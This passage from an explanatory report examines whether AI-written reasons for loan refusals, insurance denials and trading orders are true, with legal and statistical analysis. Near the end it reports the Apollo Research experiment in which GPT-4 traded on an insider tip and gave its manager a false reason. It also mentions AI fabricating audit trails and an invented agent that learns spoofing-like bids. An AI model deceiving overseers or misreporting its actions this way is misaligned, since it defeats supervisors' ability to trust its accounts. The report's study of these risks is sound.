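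The model was first trained to imitate explanations and decisions that GPT-5 had written for 30,000 applications. It was then trained on another 15,000 and rewarded whenever its decision matched the real lender's. Finally, on 1,000 applications, it was rewarded for writing to applicants politely and at an eighth-grade reading level or below.

The first two stages made the decisions more accurate. The version of LEXMA that writes for loan officers agreed with the real lenders on 84.5% of test applications, compared with 62.7% for the original Qwen model and 63.9% for GPT-5. Those two models are weak baselines, because approving everyone would have scored about 75%. XGBoost scored higher than LEXMA, at 87.5%.

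In the reader studies, the researchers showed people pairs of explanations, one from LEXMA and one from the original Qwen model. Three loan professionals with at least 14 years of experience preferred LEXMA's in 24 of 30 comparisons. An online panel of 108 people, who judged the letters written for applicants, preferred LEXMA's in 418 of 536. On a five-point scale, the panel's trust in the letters rose from 3.7 to 4.1 and its satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.4.

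None of this shows that the explanations are true. The readers saw a summary of the application, so they could judge whether a reason was sensible, but they could not tell whether it had affected the decision. They may also have given higher ratings because the decisions were better. The original model was wrong more than a third of the time, and the largest change in the loan professionals' scores was in how well the explanation and decision fitted the file, which rose from 2.2 to 3.9. Nobody compared LEXMA's letters with the ordinary reason codes that a lender would be replacing.

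Cheng and colleagues argue that writing the explanation first ties it to the decision, since the model reads its own explanation before it decides. This order does let the explanation influence the decision, but a model can also lean towards refusal while it reads the file and then write an explanation to match, as happened in the hint tests. Cheng and colleagues report no input-change test, which could have checked for this.

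Two features of the training make false reasons more likely. When GPT-5's first decision differed from the real lender's, the researchers told it it was wrong and had it write a new explanation as if this were its first attempt. LEXMA therefore learned partly from reasons that GPT-5 had written to fit a known answer. The public records also lack detailed credit histories. If a lender refused someone because of a late bill, the bill was missing from LEXMA's data, but LEXMA was still rewarded for refusing. It could then learn to cite something in the record, such as the debt ratio, as the reason.

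The published figures also raise doubts about a central claim that the officer's version and the applicant's version follow the same decision rule. Cheng and colleagues report that the training in tone left accuracy essentially unchanged. But if three quarters of the test applications were approvals, as in the full data, the officer's version would approve about 29% of the applications that real lenders had refused, and the applicant's version about 59%. The two would reach opposite decisions on at least one application in eight. A lender that used both could end up with a memo explaining why an application was refused and a friendly letter explaining why the same application was approved.

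### When a true reason doesn't help

If high debt and a short time in a job are each enough for a refusal, an accurate reason may not help the invented applicant get credit. The lender could truthfully tell her "Declined: debt-to-income 46%", then refuse her again after she had paid off her debts because she hadn't been in her job long enough.

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often language models write explanations of this kind. An explanation passes the test if some change to the facts it mentions would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. Let R₁ to Rₖ be the smallest sets of changeable facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let C be the changeable facts that the explanation mentions. Then the explanation passes if and only if

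$$C \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, k$$

It has to mention at least one fact from every set. With C = {debt}, R₁ = {debt} and R₂ = {job}, the one-line refusal fails because it mentions no fact from R₂.

The November study covered four sets of rules for access to computer systems and three for American public benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid), but used no credit data. Because the rules are exact, Arunkumar could calculate every reason for each refusal. Twenty models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received the rules, the request and the decision, and explained the refusal in two to four sentences. Another language model listed the facts each explanation mentioned. On a sample of 200, its lists led to the same verdict as a human's 95% of the time.

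For refusals with more than one reason, the five leading commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed in 23% to 70%. Letting models reason first raised the pass rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. Refusals with at least four separate reasons remained difficult, and the commercial models averaged 84% on them.

Arunkumar found that the correctness of the stated reasons was almost no use in predicting which explanations would help. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% left the person with another refusal after acting on them. Language models asked to judge whether the reasons were true also failed to identify the helpful explanations. When asked whether acting on the reasons would work, GPT-6 Luna could usually tell which explanations would help.

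The four-sentence limit was part of the problem. In a test of three small models, having them write to the applicant instead of for an audit log made little difference while the limit remained, but lifting it raised the pass rate by 10 to 25 percentage points. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal worked better, raising the pass rate of 14 of the 15 open models by 14 to 61 points. Asking the three small models what the applicant should change didn't help, although a lender would probably try that first.

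The pass rates are also generous, because an explanation passes if it mentions the right facts, even if it doesn't say what to do about them. Arunkumar applied the changes that 13 models suggested in explanations addressed to the person, and these changes reversed the decision in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

Lending will differ from these benefit rules where a score combines many facts and no single one is decisive. But many lenders also apply fixed cut-offs, which create the same problem. Following the American guidance that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant can then leave out a reason the applicant needs. If five separate rules each require a refusal, a notice with four reasons can be accurate, but an applicant who fixes only those four problems will be refused again.

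### Comparing the designs

| Design | Evidence on whether the reasons are true | Evidence on what readers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The language model works out another system's reasons | Without examples, an overlap of 0.06 to 0.23 with the scoring models' top four inputs (Geng and colleagues) | None |
| The language model words reasons that the lender supplies | One error in 3,000 copied lists (Geng and colleagues); three reversed directions in the one letter audited (Pratama and Tseng) | None |
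| One model learns to decide and explain | None | Readers chose its explanations over an untrained model's in about 80% of comparisons (Cheng and colleagues) |

Arunkumar's results also favour supplying the reasons. When the prompt listed every reason for the refusal, the three small models passed in 95% of cases on average, compared with between 23% and 40% when they had to work out the reasons from the rules. A lender doesn't need the most capable model if its own software finds the reasons.

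Supplying the language model with the attributed reasons also gives the lender a list to compare with the letter. LEXMA provides no such list, and asking customers whether the letters are clear and trustworthy wouldn't show the lender whether they are true. Supplying the reasons is safer, but the language model then can't add anything the attribution has missed, so the lender still has to choose a sensible baseline and look for inputs that hide others.

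When a lender uses a language model to make credit decisions, it has no scoring model to supply the reasons. It can instead test how changing the inputs affects the decision, then have a language model put the results into words. These tests require many runs per application, but only refused applicants need them.

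## Insurance claims, notices of denial and appeal statistics

An insurer has less freedom than a lender to refuse someone. The claimant or her employer has already paid for cover, and the contract determines what the insurer owes. An adequate reason for a denial must therefore connect a term of the contract to a fact about the claimant. Health insurers in the United States publish how often they reverse denials on appeal, and critics often treat that figure as an error rate.

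### What an employer health plan must write

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs most health plans that private American employers offer. Section 503, quoted in a Labor Department notice on govinfo, entitles people to the specific reasons for a denial, "written in a manner calculated to be understood by the participant". The department's regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Claims procedure*, also requires a denial notice to cite the plan provisions behind the decision, describe any further material the claimant should send and why, and explain how to appeal.

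A health plan's denial notice must also include any internal guideline or similar criterion the plan relied on, or offer a free copy. If the plan found the treatment medically unnecessary, the notice must explain the clinical judgment by applying the plan's terms to the claimant's medical circumstances, or offer that explanation free on request.

Consider an invented claimant, a man of 58 who has broken his hip. His doctor asks his employer's plan to cover two weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physiotherapy after a hospital stay. The plan's language model might write this:

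> Denied: not medically necessary

Or it might write this:

> Your plan covers a skilled nursing facility only if you need daily skilled care that you cannot receive at home (section 4.2). Under our guideline, a patient who can walk 50 feet without help can receive physiotherapy at home. The hospital's note of 3 March records that you walked 60 feet without help.

The one-line denial omits the policy term, the clinical criterion and the fact in the file that failed it, and the patient might have an answer to any of them. Given those details, he may remember that two nurses were holding him up on 3 March and ask the hospital to correct its note. His doctor may object that the guideline ignores the stairs to his flat, and a lawyer can check the wording of section 4.2. If they have only the one-line denial, the doctor will probably send a general letter about the value of physiotherapy, and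 the mistake in the note will remain.

"Not medically necessary" is also less informative than the lender's "debt-to-income 46%", because it states a conclusion but no fact that anyone could test. By contrast, the insurer can test "without help" by changing it to "with two people helping" and running the case again.

The one-line denial doesn't satisfy the regulation, but the plan could come close by citing section 4.2 and adding standard paragraphs about appeals and free copies. A court might still find "not medically necessary" too vague to count as a specific reason. Even if the court accepted it, the plan would need a clinical explanation to send the man when he asked for one. If a language model made the judgment and the insurer stored only one line, the explanation he receives will be new text, which may not match the original basis for the denial.

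Claimants for disability benefits get more explanation in the first denial notice. The notice must discuss the decision and explain why the plan disagreed with the claimant's own doctors or with any expert it consulted, even one whose advice it didn't rely on. The plan must also supply its internal criteria or state that it has none.

Besides letters, the regulation requires plans to have safeguards that verify that their decisions follow the plan documents and, where appropriate, treat similar claimants consistently. One claimant's letter, however good, is not enough to verify that consistency.

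### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare Advantage is its privately run alternative. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment, for some services. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons whenever they deny prior authorization, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*.

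A 2023 rule bars Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF. A doctor therefore needs to see the clinical criterion behind a denial to compare it with Medicare's own, and a notice that says only "not medically necessary" doesn't include it.

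Insurers follow a different procedure when they stop paying for a nursing-facility stay that has already begun. The patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage with the date coverage ends and instructions for a fast appeal. Under Medicare's regulations, the insurer has to give her a detailed explanation, including the facts of her case, only after she appeals. She must therefore decide whether to appeal before she knows the reasons for the decision.

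### What state rules on AI add

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Each state decides whether to issue it. The bulletin states that existing laws on unfair claims practices apply to decisions insurers make with AI. Under it, insurers should keep a written programme for governing the AI systems they use, including those they buy, and have documentation ready for examiners. They should also have procedures for telling consumers that AI is in use, but the bulletin doesn't prescribe the contents of a denial letter, so it helps examiners more than people whose claims are denied.

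California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool an insurer uses in these reviews must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. A language model could still draft the man's letter in California, but a clinician would have to make the judgment, and the letter should give the clinician's reasons.

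These state rules do not cover many of the people discussed so far. ERISA exempts self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, from state insurance law. Such plans cover most workers with employer insurance, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), and no public data exist on their prior authorization decisions. Federal law also displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, which was an obstacle for patients who sued UnitedHealth.

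### The nH Predict case

nH Predict is a forecasting tool, not a language model. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, from a newsletter critical of insurers, describes how it compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it.

In November 2023, patients and patients' estates sued both companies in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle at 91. According to the newsletter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

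The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the insurance agreements. UnitedHealth calls the claim that the tool makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise". No court has yet decided who is right.

Clough (2025), in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, dates the first important ruling to 13 February 2025. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law preempted them. The law firm AGG notes in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* that the court would not exempt claims under state unfair insurance practices statutes from preemption. But Tunheim let the patients sue for breach of contract and related bad faith, because UnitedHealth's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

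The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) shows what evidence such a claim requires. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to replace physicians, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. It does not have to produce the source code, the data, or the rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving that UnitedHealth used the tool to make a decision it had promised to leave to clinicians, even if no one explained how nH Predict arrived at Lokken's 19 days and every file contained a well-written reason.

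The same order cites a Senate investigation which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court treated this as grounds for demanding documents. The increase alone doesn't show that the tool caused it, since company policy or staff incentives could have changed at the same time.

In its latest ruling, a procedural one issued on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The amendment concerns a filed-rate defence, which holds that courts may not award damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) had objected that the amendment came more than a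 year after the deadline. The court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It included figures on naviHealth but not on nH Predict. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures concern admissions, whereas Lokken's case is about when a stay should end, so they don't prove the plaintiffs'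 allegations.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The dispute over Cigna began with a news report, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). Drawing on internal documents and former executives, it reported that company doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. The company's PxDx system flags claims in which the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. Cigna has defended the system as a way to process routine claims quickly.

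Patients then sued in California. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, their complaint alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, finding those legal claims sufficient without deciding whether the patients had proved them. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

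If the allegation is true, a doctor approved every denial without reasoning about the case. A language model would make this harder to notice, because it could write a fluent paragraph about each patient's symptoms for the doctor to approve just as quickly. A patient who read that paragraph would assume that someone had opened the file. The time each doctor spent on each case would be better evidence of review than the paragraph.

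### What a reversal rate proves

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the nH Predict complaint. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the same complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The figure is therefore little evidence about the denials that patients did not appeal.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. People appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 80 and upholds 20. Assume that every reversal marks an error and every upheld denial was correct. Then between 80 and 980 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 8% to 98%, depending on how many of the 900 unappealed denials were correct.

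More generally, let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of appeals that end in reversal, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The share of all denials that are wrong is

$$e = ar + (1-a)u$$

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1,

$$ar \le e \le 1 - a(1-r)$$

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of denials that people appeal. An insurer that reversed every appealed denial would raise both bounds, but if people appealed 10% of denials, the bounds would still be 90 percentage points apart.

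KFF provides the latest Medicare Advantage data that include an appeal rate. In 2024 insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. If the appeals were decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong was between 9.3% (0.115 × 0.807), if every unappealed denial was right, and 97.8% (1 − 0.115 × 0.193), if every unappealed denial was wrong. That is about 380,000 to 4 million denials.

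| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insurer | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| nH Predict, as the complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

If reversals mark errors, at least one in six denials of nursing-facility admission was wrong. But the data can't support the claim that 90% of denials are wrong, or an insurer's claim that its unappealed denials were sound. Kaiser had the lowest reversal rate of the insurers in KFF's 2024 data, at 51%, but people appealed only 1.6% of its denials. The bounds on its share of wrong denials are therefore the widest of any insurer in the data, from 0.8% to 99.2%.

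Newer figures are less useful. For 2025, KFF found that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate bounds from these percentages. A 2026 federal proposal would make insurers publish the counts. The 67% figure also leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so the fall from 80.7% isn't clear evidence of better decisions.

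### When a reversal isn't an error

The bounds assume that an appeal shows whether the first decision was right. KFF points out that a reversal may instead mean that the original request lacked a document. An insurer can correctly deny a request because a scan is missing, then correctly approve it when the hospital sends the scan with the appeal. If new documents account for half of the 80 reversals in the invented example, the lower bound falls from 8% to 4%.

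The insurer is still at fault in some of these cases. An employer plan's notice must identify the missing material and explain why it is necessary. If the insurer could have asked for the scan before refusing the claim, the patient lost weeks because of a poor explanation, even if the clinical judgment was defensible.

An upheld denial can also be wrong, particularly when the insurer reviews its own work. If all 20 upheld denials were mistakes, the upper bound would rise to 100%. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial. Inspectors have suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal. It may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans in the public programme for people with low incomes) and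 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, where upheld denials get no automatic outside medical review. Reversal rates can therefore differ between two markets even if their first decisions are equally good.

### How worse letters can improve the figures

A patient who doesn't know why her insurer denied her claim has less reason to appeal and less idea of what to send. In this invented example, an insurer switches from specific denial letters to one-line letters and changes nothing else. With either kind of letter, 300 of its 1,000 denials are wrong, and every appeal reaches the correct result.

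| | Specific letters | One-line letters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong denials that people appeal | 150 | 40 |
| Correct denials that people appeal | 50 | 10 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 75% | 80% |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 15% | 4% |
| Bounds on the share of wrong denials | 15% to 95% | 4% to 99% |

The insurer could announce that reversals have fallen from 15% of denials to 4%, and a critic could reply that the reversal rate on appeal has risen from 75% to 80%. Both rates changed even though the decisions did not. The same 300 mistakes appear in both columns, but 110 more patients go without care they were entitled to. A supervisor who rewards insurers for few reversals would therefore reward them for sending worse letters.

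The Medicare Advantage figures don't record why people didn't appeal, so they can't show how much of the low appeal rate is due to poor letters. Illness and delay are also plausible reasons. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from the care-provider association LeadingAge, reports that appeals over nursing-facility admission took six days on average, while the patient waited in hospital. An insurer could measure the effect of its own letters by randomly sending patients either a specific or a standard version and comparing the appeal rates.

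### Auditing the denials that nobody appealed

A random audit supplies the missing number, u. Suppose independent clinicians review 400 randomly chosen denials from the unappealed ones in KFF's 2024 data and find that 80 were wrong. That is 20%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The estimate for all denials becomes

$$e = 0.093 + 0.885 \times 0.20 \approx 0.27$$

with a range of roughly 24% to 30%. Four hundred files would have replaced a range of 88 points with one of about seven, as long as reversals still count as errors. The clinicians can check that assumption as well, by sampling some appealed denials and recording separately whether each was right on the file the insurer had and whether it was right on the full medical record.

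The reviewers should judge each file before they read the insurer's reason, since a plausible reason could influence them. They can then compare their judgment with that reason. A denial may be correct even though its letter gives the wrong reason, and appeal statistics would not show this.

The inspector general did a similar audit for a 2022 report, examining a random sample of prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF found that people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and that insurers reversed more than 80% of those. The audit covered only one week and used its own definition of an error, but the comparison suggests that patients and doctors mostly appealed denials that were wrong, and that a reversal rate greatly overstates how often insurers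 err.

That audit predates language models, so its 13% figure may no longer be accurate. The inspector general plans "an in-depth review of a sample of case files" on care after a hospital stay, according to LeadingAge. To find out whether the stated reasons decided the cases, the reviewers would need to include denials that nobody appealed and examine the insurers' internal records as well as the letters.

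## Trading decisions, records and proof of intent

A trading firm usually doesn't have to give anyone a reason for an order, whereas a patient can demand the reason for a denied insurance claim. Someone buying shares doesn't know who is selling them and can't ask why. There are exceptions, such as an EU client's right to ask a broker to show that it followed its policy for executing orders. Supervisors may still have to reconstruct a few seconds of trading months later, and the firm's own risk staff may have to stop a faulty system while it is running.

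One written reason may also have to cover thousands of orders. Language models are too slow to reason through every order in fast markets, so a firm is more likely to use a model to choose a strategy or target position and a faster program to place the orders.

### Controls and records

Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive on markets in financial instruments, sets the main EU duties for firms that trade by algorithm. They must set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, fully test and monitor their systems, and make sure that nobody can use the systems for market abuse. A national supervisor can demand a description of a firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests, but the article does not require firms to give a reason for each order.

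High-frequency traders must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions*, a chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which supplements Article 17, requires them to record each order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. The regulation also requires firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

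Whether these rules apply to a language model depends on its role. In a February supervisory briefing, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), explained that a firm is trading algorithmically if a model sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a trader has to approve every order. The firm isn't trading algorithmically if the model only alerts the trader to an opportunity and she sets the order's terms herself. Many current uses may fall outside the rules. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the AI agents that UK firms reported to the Bank of England and the FCA mostly support decisions that people make and carry out.

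Firms must test an algorithm again after any material change. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A firm that rents a language model could miss such a change if the provider updates the model without notice. The firm is still fully responsible, so its contract needs to require the provider to supply enough information for the firm to show that it complies.

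ESMA also expects algorithms to be explainable and firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It bases this on a rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's systems operate. This calls for an explanation of the system, which one-line reasons for individual orders would not provide, however many there were. The briefing isn't binding. The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply, because the Act doesn't currently classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

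The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, also relies on controls. A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes in August 2012 and lost the firm more than $460 million. A working limit on the orders' total would have helped Knight at the time, whereas an explanation for each order would not.

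### What regulators have added for language models

American and British regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to language models. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, discussed AI agents for the first time in an annual report published in December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's advice on logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms also consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and where a person should oversee them. FINRA's chief information officer told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

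A firm could follow the advice on logs and still have no chain of thought, because its provider may not show it one. According to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI In Financial Services* (2026), FINRA warned in January that multi-step reasoning can make an agent's behaviour hard to trace, explain or reconstruct.

In the UK, the FCA published examples of good practice in October 2026 but proposed no new rules. It found that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, and National Law Review reports that this led to gaps in documentation. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA's guidance on agents expects firms to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need in normal and stressed conditions. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed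 its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* cites an analysis that found at least ten brokers and platform vendors had connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. No regulator had written rules specifically for this practice.

The source of the log also matters. AI could fabricate audit trails and transaction histories to hide financial crime, according to a Mondaq summary of the FCA's 2026 horizon scan. A firm should therefore take the times and quantities of its orders from the trading system or the exchange. An agent's own account of what it did is another stated rationale, and the firm has to check it against those records.

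### Where figures already count as evidence

Firms judge the execution of orders mainly by price. Suppose a fund decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50.00, and its algorithm pays $50.04 on average. The usual measure of the cost is

$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{\text{average price paid} - \text{price at the decision}}{\text{price at the decision}} = \frac{0.04}{50.00} = 0.08\%$$

This order cost the fund $400 more than it would have at the price when the fund decided to buy. A single result means little because the price might have risen anyway, but over 5,000 orders the fund can compare two algorithms without needing an explanation for any purchase.

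Back-tests run a strategy or a risk model on past data. Under international banking standards, supervisors use them to check banks' estimates of their trading losses. A bank estimates a daily loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 days in a trading year of 250. If losses exceed the estimate on ten or more days, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty, regardless of how the bank says the model works.

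Training data that covers events after the test date can distort back-tests of language models. For example, if a model's training data runs to mid-2026, it may include reports that a company collapsed in March. If a firm tests the model on data from January and it sells the company's shares, those reports may have influenced the sale. The model's stated rationale could cite the company's debts, which would sound sensible and hide that influence. The firm can avoid this by testing the model only on events after its training data ends, though that leaves much less data.

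Limits work even when nobody knows why a system placed an order. EU firms must have controls on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages they send and on repeated automatic trades. ESMA expects firms to prevent traders from overriding hard limits on their own. When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, firms must apply volume and value limits to the whole order as well as to each part, because every part could pass even if the total was far too big.

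None of these measures is good at detecting misconduct that makes money. An insider trade can improve a strategy's returns while staying within every limit, so a firm that judged its model only by these figures could reward it for breaking the law.

### One order sequence under two laws

Spoofing usually means placing orders to move the price and cancelling them before they trade. For futures, the US Commodity Exchange Act defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's 2013 guidance, recklessness isn't enough. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, without requiring intent. A separate EU directive on criminal penalties requires intent.

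In this invented sequence, a firm's AI agent trades a stock-index future worth $50 a point:

| Time | What the agent does | Best bid from other traders |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Offers to sell 20 contracts at 5,002 | 5,000 |
| 10:00:01 | Bids for 600 contracts at 4,999 | Starts to rise |
| 10:00:03 | Sells its 20 contracts at 5,002 | 5,002 |
| 10:00:04 | Cancels its bids for all 600 contracts | Falls back to 5,000 |

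The firm made $2,000 more than it would have by selling 20 contracts at 5,000. The agent logged its reason for the last step as "Cancelled: liquidity changed". This brief reason fits at least three different histories.

In the first, a trader told the agent to use large bids to push up the price and then withdraw them. This is spoofing under US law, and the instruction is the best evidence of intent. It is also manipulation under EU law, because the bids signalled demand that didn't exist.

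In the second case, a client had asked the firm to buy 600 contracts and withdrew the request at 10:00:03. The firm meant to buy when it placed the bids, so this isn't spoofing in the US. In the EU, the firm would argue that the signal was true because the client did want the contracts. The reason for the order matters under both laws, but the client's timestamped message would be much better evidence of it than anything the agent wrote.

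In the third, nobody wanted the price to move. The agent had learned from earlier profits to place large bids and withdraw them, and its text never mentioned the effect on other traders. American prosecutors would struggle to find a person who intended to cancel the bids, though staff who noticed the pattern and left the agent running would be in a weaker legal position. An EU supervisor could still take action because the bids sent a misleading signal. A-Team Insight notes that existing market surveillance relies on identifiable actors, trading patterns, communications and intent, all of which agents complicate.

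Statistics can help prove intent. When a US appeals court upheld Michael Coscia's spoofing conviction in 2017, the evidence included the pattern of his trades and his programmer's testimony about the purpose of the software. Coscia's small orders on one side of the market were often filled, while his large orders on the other side almost never were.

Suppose the invented agent repeats its sequence 400 times in a month. It sells its 20 contracts 380 times, but buys only 720 of the 240,000 contracts it bids for, or 0.3%. A single cancelled bid proves little, because traders often cancel orders for ordinary reasons, but clients changing their minds is an unlikely explanation for 400 cancelled bids.

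The firm could also run an input-change test by replaying the sequence in a simulator without the 20 contracts to sell. If the agent no longer bids for 600, the bids depended on the sale, and the story about the client looks doubtful. The result would be evidence of how the agent works, but a court would still need to connect it to what a person intended. The simulated market may also react differently from the real one.

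### The simulated insider trade

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiment on an AI trader's stated reasons. They had GPT-4 manage a portfolio for a simulated firm under pressure to improve its results. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, along with information that management disapproved of insider trading. In many runs it bought the shares anyway, then gave its manager a different reason, such as market trends.

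The researchers had also given the model a private space to reason, where it wrote about the tip and the need to conceal it. A firm that stored only the model's report would have kept a plausible but false account and lost the text that contradicted it. However, in many cases in the hint tests, the reasoning itself omitted the hint's influence, so a firm can't rely on finding such an admission there.

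The experiment can't show how often a current model would do this at a real firm, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the researchers designed the scenario to put the model under pressure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the scenario in 2025 to test lie detectors on a later model, Llama 3.3, which also wrote deceptive reports.

In an insider-trading case, the prompt may matter more than any reason the model gives. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who has inside information and trades in the shares concerned can be presumed to have used it, unless they rebut the presumption. If the firm's log shows that an inside tip was in the prompt before the model bought the shares, an investigator has strong evidence even if the model wrote only "Buy: positive momentum". The firm can test that reason by running the same prompt 20 times with the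 tip and 20 times without it. Momentum would be a poor explanation if the model bought in 15 of the runs with the tip and only two of the runs without it.

### Algorithms that collude without a plan

Some harmful trading may involve no tip in the prompt and no plan in anyone's messages. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders with private information about an asset's value. If such traders buy heavily, the price rises and reveals what they know. They earn the most as a group when they all trade cautiously, but each is tempted to trade more than the others, and this competition reduces their profits.

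Yang (2025), who discussed the study at a workshop, describes the traders as Q-learning algorithms in a repeated game. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q of how profitable each action a is in each situation s. After each round, the standard method updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

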